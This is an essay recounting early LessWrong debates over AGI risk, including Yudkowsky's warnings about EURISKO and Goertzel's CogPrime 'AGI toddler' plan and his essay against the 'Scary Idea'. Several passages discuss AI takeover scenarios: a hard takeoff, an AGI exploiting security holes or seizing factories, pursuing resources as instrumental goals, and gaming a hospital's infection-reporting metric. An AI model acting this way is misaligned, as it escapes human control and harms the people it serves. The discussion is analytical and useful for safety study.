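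When another reader asked for the reasoning, he said that a Friendly AI must modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. Such a theory would look something like probability theory and decision theory (the mathematics of choosing well), but more powerful and general. EURISKO, by contrast, changed itself by throwing together whatever worked. He said EURISKO had not gone far enough in this direction to be dangerous, but it was a first step, and he did not want people to take the next ones.

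His answer drew many objections. One reader pointed to a leading research group's 2005 paper about a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares wide, and doubted that such a system would soon take over the world. Others suspected that Lenat had done most of the intellectual work credited to EURISKO. One of Yudkowsky's supporters replied that, since nobody knew how long Friendly AI would take, any progress toward AGI without equal progress on safety made things worse, even if AGI was a hundred years away.

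The warning also drew interest to the project. One reader wrote that because Yudkowsky seemed to believe Lenat had come near a hard takeoff, there was more reason than ever to be interested in rebuilding the program. Yudkowsky said he avoided discussing dangerous paths until somebody he could influence began to recommend one, because there were "plenty of idiots to take it as an instruction manual". Another reader disliked this reliance on secrecy and thought it better for careful people to know as much as careless ones, so that the careful people could build countermeasures in time.

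Ignorance held the project back more than caution did. Another member put three of Lenat's papers online, but after half an hour with them cousin_it still could not tell what the program's main loop looked like. The secrecy eventually ended when people found EURISKO's source code in public archives and got it running.

Someone in the thread suggested that if Yudkowsky wrote up what he had found about the safe approach, bright young people might work on that instead of on EURISKO. He replied that he had written about some of the concepts but still needed to collect the posts on a wiki page. A reader later asked whether he had ever done so. This left him in a weak position to recruit people away from programming. EURISKO offered a definite task that a volunteer could start that evening, while the alternative was a theory that did not exist yet, with its starting points scattered across several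 years of essays.

### Advice for AI makers

Seven months later the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who went on to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked LessWrong for help in *Advice for AI makers* (Armstrong, 2010). A friend of his was about to start programming AI seriously and wanted to know how to make it safer. Armstrong thought the friend was unlikely to have any great success, but he hoped to turn the replies into a short set of warnings for others like him. He added that "don't do it" was good advice, but that the friend would probably ignore it.

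Yudkowsky gave that advice anyway, as a joke. He quoted someone who had heard a voice telling him to give up and was scared because it sounded like Ben Kenobi, the wise old teacher in *Star Wars*.

Another reader tried to be more useful, and advised anyone making AI as a tool to study statistics and machine learning first. The reader said that people aiming at a self-improving AI should learn fundamental mathematics and computer science instead of approaching it as AI, because most of the field's techniques do not work for Friendly AI. After several years of such study, the friend might be able to help with a different problem, but the advice gave him no way to make the program he was about to write any safer.

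Readers seem to have preferred the reply from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular contributor, which scored 35 in readers' votes against 14 for Yudkowsky's. Dai asked about the awkward example set by the institute's own research director, Ben Goertzel. Dai later added that Goertzel expected to take over Hugo de Garis's laboratory once the paperwork went through.

The advice could be right whatever the institute did with its money, so Dai's question does not refute it. But an outsider would reasonably ask why he should abandon his project when the people warning him had sponsored a better-funded one. The private answer was that Yudkowsky did not expect Goertzel to succeed. That would have applied to Armstrong's friend too, in which case the friend had no need to stop.

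The institute may have had more effect by making builders aware of the problem of Friendly AI than by telling them to stop. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor, told GiveWell's co-founder that pointing out this problem was by far the institute's most important contribution (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He said the AI developers he had talked to did not necessarily know about it.

### From "not proven safe" to "do not build"

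Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises, which he did not. Even if one does, the premises support a narrower prohibition than Yudkowsky's. If an advanced AGI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone, nobody should run one. But a rule against rebuilding EURISKO or writing OpenCog needs further assumptions, because both were far from advanced AGI.

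Yudkowsky's answer to cousin_it depends on builders being unable to tell when they are getting close to the dangerous step. If they could tell, they might work on harmless systems for decades and stop in time. The comparison with Fermi is awkward for Yudkowsky here, because Fermi knew roughly how large a pile would sustain a reaction, both from a good theory and from measurements of smaller piles that could not. Yudkowsky could answer that neutrons behaved the same way in the small piles and the large one, while a machine may behave quite differently once it can outwit its makers. Nobody in 2009 could show whether AI would resemble the piles in this respect.

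The advice also depends on the theory advancing without early systems to study. One critic in the EURISKO thread compared this to inventing a ground fault interrupter, the device that cuts the power before it electrocutes someone, before anyone had discovered electricity. When another reader mocked haphazard AI research by comparing it to designing aircraft by adding feathers, somebody replied that trial and error had produced aeroplanes before pure theory did. That method was workable for early aviators because each crash killed only a few people. A reader who had tried both approaches gave a better reason to doubt the value of studying improvised systems, though it rests on one person's experience. He had once favoured this, but after taking up more rigorous methods he found that his old intuitions carried over only as "naive clumsy caricatures".

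If one builder quit, the others would carry on. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 0.5 percent chance every year of producing a dangerous AGI. The average wait for the first is about twenty years. If one project gives up, the wait grows by about two years, which helps only if the theory is finished in that time or the person who quit helps to finish it. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in the 2008 chapter, where he called plans that need everyone's cooperation unworkable and wrote that halting a technology usually requires such a plan. He preferred to speed up the desirable technology, which a small and determined group could do alone. His advice to individual builders therefore made most sense as recruitment, since Armstrong's friend would do little good by quitting unless he then learned the mathematics.

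Waiting also has to do more good than harm, and a LessWrong member called rwallace argued that it would not. He feared that talented people would be frightened away from ambitious software, which civilisation needed to manage its growing complexity and eventually to spread beyond Earth. The easily reached fossil fuels that had powered industrialisation were largely gone, so a society that stagnated might not get a second chance. An opponent replied that these dangers would develop more slowly than the danger from careless AGI. Another broke the argument into six claims that all had to be true, gave each a rough probability, and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. The lowest probability, a guess of 1 in 100, was for the claim that worry about unfriendly AI would be what blocked the crucial advance. The same method could make Yudkowsky's case look improbable too, since it also needs several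 uncertain claims to be true.

In that discussion, rwallace was asked, in effect, what he would do if he shared the fear of AGI. He said he would put all available resources into Friendly AI, but that a provably Friendly design was impossible with the tools of 2009. He would therefore build a series of self-improving AIs, starting with unintelligent ones that had crude safeguards, and use each to work out better safeguards for the next.

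## The October 2010 proposal to build an "AGI toddler"

Goertzel also wanted to begin with simple machines and learn from them, and he had worked out what it would cost. In a blog post of 10 October 2010, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, he announced that he and his co-authors had nearly finished *Building Better Minds*, a 900-page book about an AGI design called CogPrime (Goertzel, 2010). He believed the design would produce a human-level thinking machine that ran on existing computers, but he lacked the money to build it.

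He proposed to start with an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly a small child's general intelligence that would control a robot or a character in a virtual world. People would teach it, study it and then build on it. Developers might make fairly humanlike AGIs, or combine the toddler with specialised programs to get minds that far surpassed people at particular kinds of work.

Some of his readers hoped he would never get the money. The argument that followed in the comments made his disagreement with the institute public.

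### How CogPrime was meant to work

Goertzel had been refining the CogPrime design since about 1996, first at Webmind and then at Novamente. The design combined several methods around one shared memory, the AtomSpace. In a post the following month, Goertzel described the AtomSpace as a weighted, labelled hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of items. For example, one link could join Anna, Tom and a red block to record that Anna gave Tom the block. The label would mark the link as an act of giving, and a weight could show the system's confidence level that it had happened.

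The reasoning program PLN and the program-writing program MOSES both worked on this memory. A component called RelEx turned English sentences into logical relations, and another, NLGen, produced sentences in reply. A further component controlled a body, which in 2010 was a virtual dog that learned new behaviour by imitation and reward. At Xiamen University, one doctoral student was adding a version of Psi, a psychological model of motivation, and another was improving MOSES to connect it with PLN.

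The book's last chapter described how the finished system would respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." The language component could analyse the sentence, but the system would also need to estimate what its teacher expected. It might reason that another tower would not surprise a teacher who had just watched it build ten, then search for a series of movements to build an arch.

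Goertzel planned to program the toddler with more precise versions of the growth, choice and joy he had favoured in 2004, along with specific principles about how to treat humans and other sentient beings, and to leave the rest to teachers. One reader asked whether people could read the machine's thoughts and catch evil ones early. Joel Pitt, the OpenCog developer, answered that they could read only some of them. Other parts of the network would emerge as the system developed, and might not correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers would therefore have to judge the toddler partly by its behaviour, which Yudkowsky did not trust as evidence about stronger machines.

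Goertzel estimated that programmers had already implemented about 40 percent of CogPrime, depending on how one measured it. He warned that 40 percent of a brain would not provide 40 percent of its function. Apart from the core infrastructure, the programmers had mostly built what was useful for Novamente's commercial projects, which was not necessarily what an AGI needed most.

### Thirty-three people for five years

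Goertzel wanted about ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robotics and five to build the virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to handle documentation brought the staff to 30. He would coordinate the work with his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager, bringing the total to 33.

He assumed an average cost of $130,000 a year per person, including overheads, in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. This came to $4.29 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, for a total of $25 million over five years. He estimated that the same work would cost about $13 million in Brazil or China, or $10 million with more local staff. Even the cheapest version, at $2 million a year, would have cost about five times the Singularity Institute's entire planned spending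 for 2008.

Goertzel thought the team could probably produce the toddler in five years, though it might take three, or seven to eight. At $5 million a year, the project would cost $15 million to $40 million in the United States. He was much more confident that the team would make enough visible progress in five years to attract more funding.

For this forecast to come true, the parts of CogPrime had to work, and together they had to produce a human-level mind. Goertzel thought the parts would very likely work, although he acknowledged that the team would have to solve several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis. If there were ten independent problems and the team had a 90 percent chance of solving each, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of solving them all. There was even less evidence that the parts would produce a mind together, because so far people had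 mostly used them separately.

Potential donors had the same difficulty. Goertzel had talked to several people who could afford the project, and he believed many of them would fund it if they were confident it would succeed. But an AI expert at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. *The Singularity Is Near*, by the famously optimistic Ray Kurzweil, gave the date as 2029, and Goertzel supposed that an investor who accepted that date would start worrying in about 2025. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight, but he needed the donors' money to produce it.

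### The readers who hoped he would fail

An anonymous reader was glad that Goertzel lacked funding. Since nobody had solved the Friendly AI problem, the reader wrote, his work would only bring the end of the world a bit closer. In another anonymous comment, someone, probably the same person, argued that humanity had to get AGI exactly right the first time. The commenter accepted that people might learn something by building such systems, provided nobody ran one until the theory was complete. This concession was of no use to Goertzel, who could not teach or study an AGI toddler without running it.

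Goertzel replied that expecting a solution from theory alone seemed fanciful, and that the theorists had made no progress as far as he could tell. He suspected that some other technology would ruin humanity long before they finished, unless people first built an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He had called the same idea "AI Big Brother" in a 2004 essay.

The anonymous reader replied by citing Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* and the possibility of a hard takeoff, and added that even a slowly improving AGI might behave well until it was strong enough to wipe people out. The reader apologised for hoping that someone's life's work would fail, but wrote that "humanity's existence just appears a bit more important".

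Goertzel objected that the post stated its main claim and then referred to a long argument that Yudkowsky had not summarised. He also thought the claim was false. In his view, human values form a self-organising system, and if one part disappears, the others grow something related in its place. This may well be true of a human society, whose members still have human brains from which a lost value could regrow, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that never had the value or a human brain.

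A reader called nick012000 argued that even if Goertzel was 99.9 percent sure that Yudkowsky was wrong, the remaining 0.1 percent chance of killing six billion people was equivalent to killing six million for certain. Building an AGI without being completely sure of its safety was therefore, he wrote, like "committing the Holocaust". Pitt replied that about 50 million people die every year, and that an AI able to prevent half of those deaths would still save more people than the six million.

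Together, the two sets of figures imply that if a safe AGI would save 25 million lives a year, delaying it by a year is worthwhile when the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 25 million divided by six billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation includes only people already alive. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. The calculation also assumes that the AGI would start saving lives at once, which an AGI toddler would not do.

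Goertzel complained that his critics had first claimed that an AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly kill everyone, then, when he asked for their reasons, retreated to saying that he could not be sure it wouldn't. He agreed that he couldn't, but said the same was true of many other technologies.

Nick012000 then compared AGI to a bridge, which engineers design for the worst case, such as constant heavy traffic. Goertzel answered that engineers can do this because they have a good theory of bridges, which a large community developed through both construction and calculation. He wanted a similar theory for AGI and did not advocate creating a superhuman machine without one, but he thought researchers would have to experiment on AGI toddlers to develop it. He considered it "fantastically unlikely" that a toddler would unexpectedly turn itself into a superintelligence, and said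 the idea seemed plausible only to people who did not work on practical AGI systems. Experience with such systems is relevant, but it did not include toddlers, because nobody had yet built one.

Goertzel was more worried that while his team was carefully studying its toddler, somebody else might take it and make it more intelligent as fast as possible. This would be easy because OpenCog's code was public. He answered that the AGI Nanny might come first, since he expected its theory to be easier than that of a superhuman AGI. But if he was wrong about the order, his plan could lead to the outcome his critics feared even if toddlers were harmless.

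Some readers moved toward Goertzel's view. One who had previously heard only the institute's view said the discussion had made them think more critically about it, and a long-time supporter of the institute now thought that its slow progress was itself a threat. Goertzel was still frustrated, and wrote that at least half the comments were close to trolling. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the essay he published on 29 October in answer to the argument, Goertzel (2010) recalled that people influenced by the institute had "swamped" the comments. The hostile comments about safety seem to have come from only two or three people, though he said others had written to him privately.

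### A complaint from a programmer

Trent Waddington, a former contributor who posted as QuantumG, made the sharpest criticism of OpenCog as software. He said the project had too many philosophers and too little engineering, that nobody had touched his code in two years, and that OpenCog "does nothing".

Goertzel called the first of these comments obnoxious and listed what the software did. Commercial projects had used MOSES to analyse biological data and classify text, and one was using it to make predictions for electricity grids. RelEx had been part of the software behind an educational website. OpenCog had also guided a small humanoid robot, the Nao, around indoors and let it answer simple questions in English. But he conceded that development had slowed since 2008 for lack of money, partly because the institute had stopped paying, and that most of these uses involved single components.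 The whole system was not yet useful. Waddington soon returned to the project to fix bugs.

His complaint was more relevant to the forecast than the warnings about extinction were. If programmers could not make the existing pieces work together, the toddler would not be dangerous or informative.

### OpenCog after 2010

In his post, Goertzel said he expected to get enough money for a handful of people to work on OpenCog full-time for two years, and he later said they would use it to control a virtual human that could learn. He apparently got the money, since Dambrot (2011), who interviewed him for the science news site PhysOrg, wrote that he was applying OpenCog to characters in virtual worlds. The project was still small compared with the $25 million plan he wanted to carry out. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Alexander Kruel asked him what he would do with $100,000 for charity, which would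 have funded about a week of that plan. Goertzel said he would give it to OpenCog, which could make great use of it.

The work did not produce the toddler. *From here to AGI*, a later roadmap, proposed developing video games and other early applications side by side. In it, Goertzel and Yu admitted that complex AGI designs "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". By 2020 Goertzel had founded another organisation, SingularityNET, and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. The developers also started over with a new system, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents as a design that could reach human-level AGI through its own learning and human teaching, much as CogPrime was supposed to.

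Goertzel's longest estimate, eight years, would have ended in 2018, but he was counting from the start of full funding, which did not come in 2010. His 2006 forecast of ten years had a similar condition. Such forecasts are hard to refute because a missed date can always be blamed on a lack of funding. But his later organisations presumably gave him more people and money than he had in 2010, so the lack of an AGI toddler after sixteen years is at least some evidence that the design needed more than funding.

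In January 2026, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that "we're not there yet" on human-level AI. He was still working on Hyperon. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Shapira, he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029, the date from Kurzweil's book that he had once worried would make investors wait.

If there has been an AGI Sputnik, it came from outside the toddler project. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the head of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test. Goertzel leads that society and promotes a rival design, so he is not a neutral judge, but the objection is fair. In May he had told the society that serious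 researchers understood that scaling up large language models would not be enough to reach full human-level AGI.

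## Goertzel's essay against the "Scary Idea"

In the weeks after Goertzel asked for money to build his AGI toddler, several people emailed him to ask what he thought of the Singularity Institute's view of AI. He did not want to spend much time on the subject, but on 29 October 2010 he answered them all in one blog post. He objected to one line of thinking, common among the institute's researchers and the people around them, which he called the Scary Idea. He did not object to the institute's existence or to most of its work. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, and proposed studying early systems to learn about AGI ethics.

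### What he rejected and what he granted

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that "progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for 'provably non-dangerous AGI'", or something very similar, "is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The word "involuntary" mattered to him because he would not consider it a disaster if people freely chose to become something else. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself and wanted everyone else to have the same chance, but he also wanted ordinary humans to be able to stay as they were.

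Goertzel's wording varied over the essay. He first described the idea as the claim that anybody who succeeds in building advanced AGI will probably end the human race, which would apply to the institute's own eventual project too. Later he wrote that the Scary Idea holds that an AGI without a proof of safety is "almost sure" to kill everyone, a stronger claim than "highly likely". He admitted that people had put the idea in many ways and that his version was approximate. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader complained that the institute seemed to want people to think the end was near without committing itself to a probability that critics could attack.

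Goertzel agreed that AGI was a potential existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, though he thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. He called AGI ethics "a Very Important Problem". He also expected dramatic benefits from AGI, including protection against those other technologies. He and the institute therefore agreed that the danger existed but disagreed about how large it was and what to do about it.

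He added that most knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's views did not accept the Scary Idea either, naming Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. One LessWrong reader asked for evidence about Bostrom. Somebody cited a paper in which Bostrom urged caution about superintelligence, and the reply was that Goertzel urged caution too. To support the institute, Bostrom would have had to believe that projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race.

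### The argument he reconstructed

Goertzel had not found a clear written argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
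3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel was summarising things he had often heard and read from people associated with the institute, and he stressed that he was not quoting anyone. A flaw in one of the premises might therefore come from his summary.

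The premises also overlap. One LessWrong reader thought the claim about unproven designs more or less follows from the claims about random minds and fragile values. To reject it, the reader argued, Goertzel would have to believe that he and other researchers would somehow keep their machines within the safe part of the space of possible minds without knowing where it was.

### Whether intelligence brings kindness

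Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He thought great real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would make a machine reluctant to destroy other conscious beings. He was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

One commenter on Goertzel's essay tried to support this hope by arguing that an AGI that wiped people out would gain something once but lose the benefits of cooperating with them forever, so a sufficiently intelligent one would not do it. Another reader supported this with comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit even a party that is better at producing everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 computer chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make one chip or ten meals. The machine gives up one chip for every meal it makes, while the person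 gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the machine trades five chips for ten meals, it ends up five chips ahead, because making the meals itself would have meant making ten fewer chips.

But this only shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them. Other readers pointed out that a superintelligence might also be able to turn people and their resources into something more productive. In the example, if it could use the person's kitchen and ingredients to build a second machine, it would get 100 meals an hour instead of ten and would not have to pay for them. Another reader suggested that intelligence and empathy go together in humans because a social animal may need empathy almost as much as eyesight. An engineered machine would have no such history, and even an evolved one might have no empathy for creatures it had never lived among.

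Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, put a stronger case to Goertzel in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He referred to Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* and its argument for convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve almost any aim, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and people are using electricity that could run those computers. A machine can therefore be dangerous without a strange or hostile goal if its goal leaves people out.

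A commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's exchange thought the institute could rely on an even weaker claim. The commenter argued that neither the institute nor Goertzel knew which goals were compatible with enormous power to achieve them, so neither had a reason to think that intelligence by itself would lead toward human values or away from them. Goertzel's stated uncertainty has much the same implication, because he could not rely on intelligence to make his machine kind if he did not know whether intelligence brings kindness.

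### What "fragile" means

Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile. He considered it fairly robust because it had changed throughout history and already took many forms, and he expected it to keep changing along with AGI and other technologies. However, as in his argument with the anonymous reader earlier that month, his evidence came from societies made up entirely of humans.

Goertzel's own earlier work also supports the premise as he had worded it. In 2002 and 2004, he doubted that concern for humans would survive an AGI's radical self-improvement. He could reconcile this view with the essay by saying that human values are robust because they can change into something else, but then the values that survive might not include concern for the people alive now.

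One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the premise. The reader said the main worry was that giving a machine even roughly human values is very hard, and that most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty and reach for quick fixes. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to reduce the number of infections its staff report. The machine could keep that goal unchanged for a thousand years and pursue it by making infections harder to report.

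The complaint is largely right. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined minds that lacked a value from the start, not minds that lost it over time. He did worry about drift elsewhere, when he described machines that improve themselves haphazardly, so Goertzel had not invented the premise. But Goertzel's reply that human values evolve does not help a programmer specify them. Later in the essay, he described human value as nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, and said that people grasp it mainly through experience and empathy. The LessWrong reader noted that Goertzel presented this almost as an objection to Yudkowsky, who would have taken it as a reason for extra care.

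Another commenter on Goertzel's essay offered him a better defence, suggesting that human values may only look complex. The Mandelbrot set, a shape with endlessly intricate edges, comes from a very simple formula, and a few laws, or even one, might likewise underlie people's complicated moral judgements. If so, programmers would have much less to get right. But they would have to find those laws first, and Goertzel's own attempt in 2004 had left humans with little protection.

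### When a takeoff might start

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds confidently. He thought one was very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, so people would have lived with less capable AGIs for a while before the danger arose.

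This reply mainly gives Goertzel's view of how high AGI must get before a takeoff becomes fairly likely, and leaves most of the premise that there is such a level unchallenged. Slow progress toward a threshold is also no guide to what will happen beyond it, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor. Hanson had challenged the premise more directly in 2008 by arguing that improvements would spread through the economy. The institute evidently thought the question needed more work. In 2013, three years after Goertzel's essay, Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the dynamics of takeoff, which is included in his collected debate with Hanson.

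Goertzel said little about whether people could stop a takeoff, but his LessWrong readers discussed it. One was reasonably confident that runaway improvement was impossible until a machine was well beyond the highest human intelligence. This reader suggested that an AGI could write an improved version of itself and give the code to its researchers, who would decide whether to run it. Another asked what would keep the machine from finding a security hole and modifying itself directly. The first reader thought real danger also required control over electronics factories. Someone replied that seizing them might not be so hard, citing Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered that summer that had attacked industrial equipment.

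### How a takeoff might end

Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would turn out if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He suspected the outcome would depend on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over the coming years and decades as they experimented with early AGIs.

Goertzel's answer is fair to anyone who argues from random minds, since he did not plan to pick a mind at random. A LessWrong reader later summed up his position in roughly those terms. Someone replied that if Goertzel expected his AGI to settle on the right goals before a takeoff fixed them, he was working on Friendly AI. He and the institute would then disagree only about whether his method would work.

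Another reader compared an unproven AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts that nobody has specifically tested. In an AGI, those parts would include the ones that stop it from killing people. The machine might repair some of its own bugs, but it would have no reason to repair an error in its goals, because it would judge the repair by the faulty goals. The comparison supports the premise less than the reader supposed, because most bugs make a program crash or do something useless, and an AGI that crashed would be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a bug would have to spoil the machine's goals while leaving it very good at achieving them.

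### Possible and likely

Goertzel expected people to ask what would happen if the Scary Idea were true, even though nobody had rigorously shown it. He replied that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

Goertzel gave no probabilities, but a calculation with illustrative ones shows what he meant. If somebody builds an advanced AGI without a proof of safety, the risk that a hard takeoff then ends the human race is the probability of a takeoff multiplied by the probability of extinction if one happens. If both probabilities are 0.9, the risk is 0.81, and the Scary Idea is true as he defined it. If both are 0.3, the risk is 0.09, and the idea is false, although each step is still a serious possibility. If the two probabilities are equal, each would have to be about 0.71 for extinction to be as likely as not.

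Goertzel's distinction is therefore sound, and moderate doubts about each step are enough to reject the claim that extinction is highly likely. But he said that he could not estimate the odds of a takeoff with confidence and had no strong sense of how one would end, which is different from saying that his own estimates were moderate. Somebody who cannot choose between the high and low pairs of numbers and weights them equally arrives at a risk of 0.45. Without a good argument that extinction is likely, Goertzel was entitled to doubt that claim, but he would have needed a further argument to call extinction unlikely.

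His critics also replied that even an unlikely danger can decide what people should do. No regulator, for example, would knowingly license a power station with a 1 percent chance of ending the human race. By the kind of arithmetic nick012000 had used, a 9 percent risk of killing the 6.8 billion people then alive equals 612 million deaths, and a 1 percent risk equals 68 million.

One LessWrong reader illustrated this reply with invented values. Continuing to develop AI would be worth one unit if it went well and minus a million if it destroyed humanity, while stopping to work on Friendly AI would be worth zero. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, continuing is worth about minus 9,999 units on average. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that this estimate of the risk is correct, and AI is otherwise safe, continuing is worth about minus 99, so stopping is still better. Goertzel had called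 the Scary Idea "certainly something to keep in mind", but the reader concluded that he was not really doing so.

### The comparison with Pascal's Wager

Some readers thought this reasoning resembled Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs what they give up to live religiously. A common objection is that one can imagine other gods who would punish the people Pascal's God rewards, so the same arithmetic can support opposite ways of living. One LessWrong reader said the case against AGI had this fault because it included one huge, improbable outcome and left out all the others. The reader also thought 1 percent was too high by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

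The comparison with Pascal's argument fails if the probability is 9 percent, or even 1 percent. People distrust Pascal's argument because it works however small the probability is. At these levels, the argument about AGI depends on neither an infinite stake nor a tiny probability. Another reader observed that things with a 1 percent chance happen pretty often. Homeowners buy insurance against fires that are less likely than that, and nobody objects that they are following Pascal's argument.

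The comparison fits better when somebody answers every reduction in the probability by raising the stakes, which is easy to do by counting future generations. A commenter on Goertzel's essay, crediting Bostrom, wrote that if the value of lives adds up without limit, even a small probability of extinction matters more than very large losses and gains today. People who reject that conclusion can limit how much they will sacrifice for the future. For people who accept it, the difference between a risk of 81 percent and one of 0.001 percent hardly affects what they ought to do, so Goertzel's distinction between possible and likely becomes almost irrelevant.

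One reader raised the problem of not knowing the odds, citing the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman's work on the possible costs of climate change. Weitzman allowed for uncertainty about which probability distribution was right, as well as about the damage itself. He found that the probability of extreme damage then falls so slowly as the damage grows that the expected cost is infinite. The writer Jim Manzi objected that, by this logic, someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the most mysterious danger. The reader agreed with Manzi and added that nobody knows how likely murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners are either.

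Nick Szabo, whose essay LessWrong discussed under the title *Beware Pascal's Scams*, made a similar point about people who expected a technological singularity. Someone who buys one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds of winning, but Szabo argued that outside lotteries, a low probability estimate almost always reflects poor evidence instead of well-defined odds. He also argued that sceptics aren't obliged to disprove a catastrophe just because someone has invented a half-plausible one. His argument is probably the best support for Goertzel's position, because nobody in 2010 had measured anything that would justify an estimate of 1 percent over 0.01 percent. But poor evidence can make an estimate too low as easily as too high.

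How much evidence people need should also depend on what they plan to do with it. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction would easily justify paying a few theorists to study the problem, particularly since, as a LessWrong reader pointed out, many people worked on AI and nobody worked on a formal understanding of human goals. Another reader tentatively accepted this but thought that campaigning against all AI research would be less useful and less likely to succeed. Goertzel could have agreed with both. Accepting the Scary Idea, though, meant ending practical AGI work, a far greater sacrifice than a few salaries.

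Goertzel still thought that people might need advanced AGI to survive their other technologies. If an unproven AGI carried a 9 percent risk of extinction but would remove a 15 percent risk from nanotechnology and engineered diseases, refusing to build it would be more dangerous. These numbers are invented too, and Goertzel gave no more evidence for the protection he expected from AGI than his critics gave for the catastrophe they feared. But a calculation that includes their speculative catastrophe should also include his speculative protection, much as Pascal's wager has to account for other possible gods.

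### The fear of malicious people

Goertzel wrote that he was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs, which he considered speculative and poorly understood. He thought such people might use an early AGI directly for bad ends, or hurriedly turn one into a superhuman AGI that would do harm "of its own volition". He called these real risks that needed hard thought, but insisted that they were distinct from the Scary Idea and fairly similar to the risks of other advanced technologies.

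A reader of Goertzel's essay asked whether an invention that is dangerous in itself is really different from one that is dangerous because people might misuse it. This reader had always found the Scary Idea scary partly because at least one idiot would carry on when everyone else drew back from the danger. Someone else defended the distinction, arguing that people can build an invention and control who has access to it if the only danger is misuse, but that controlling access does not help if the invention might destroy the world simply by existing. Governments could try to restrict nuclear weapons, for example, but if a nuclear reaction had been able to set fire to the atmosphere, the only safe policy would have been never to start one.

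The distinction holds for a terrorist who uses an early AGI as a weapon, but not for somebody who hurriedly builds a superhuman one. In that case the machine causes the harm by itself because its makers did not understand it well enough, which is the accident the institute warned about. Goertzel evidently thought this accident likely enough to worry about when other people were in charge. To feel safer about his own team, he had to assume that it would be much more careful and that nobody else would get hold of its work.

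Another LessWrong reader explained why that second assumption mattered. A self-improving AGI would probably design a successor, check that it had the same values and hand over control, and each successor would do the same. Spending longer on the checks would reduce the chance of an error. A single AGI could take its time, but if its makers published the code or somebody stole it, several AGIs would be improving themselves at once, and the least cautious would get ahead. Goertzel wanted to develop AGI "carefully and openly", but openness might give the advantage to people who were not careful.

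### The cost of waiting

In his conclusion, Goertzel wrote that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and that he was glad so few did. Many people die every day, and he was sure that advanced AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend human life. He answered nick012000's comparison with the Holocaust by saying, only half seriously, that anybody who avoided building a beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

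The institute's leaders shared much of the moral view behind this remark. In January 2012 Muehlhauser opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) by listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree. These included the claims that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that humans are on a risky course in general. The two disagreed about how much present suffering could justify risking everybody's lives.

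One LessWrong reader, considering the harm of delay, noted that about 150,000 people were dying every day, which is roughly 55 million a year. Suppose, very generously to Goertzel, that an AGI would prevent all these deaths from the day it started running, and that waiting long enough would remove the risk of extinction completely. If only the 6.8 billion people then alive count, an 81 percent risk would justify a delay of about 100 years, a 9 percent risk about 11 years, and a 1 percent risk about 15 months. The reader who thought 1 percent was far too high would have accepted a delay of no more than four or five days.

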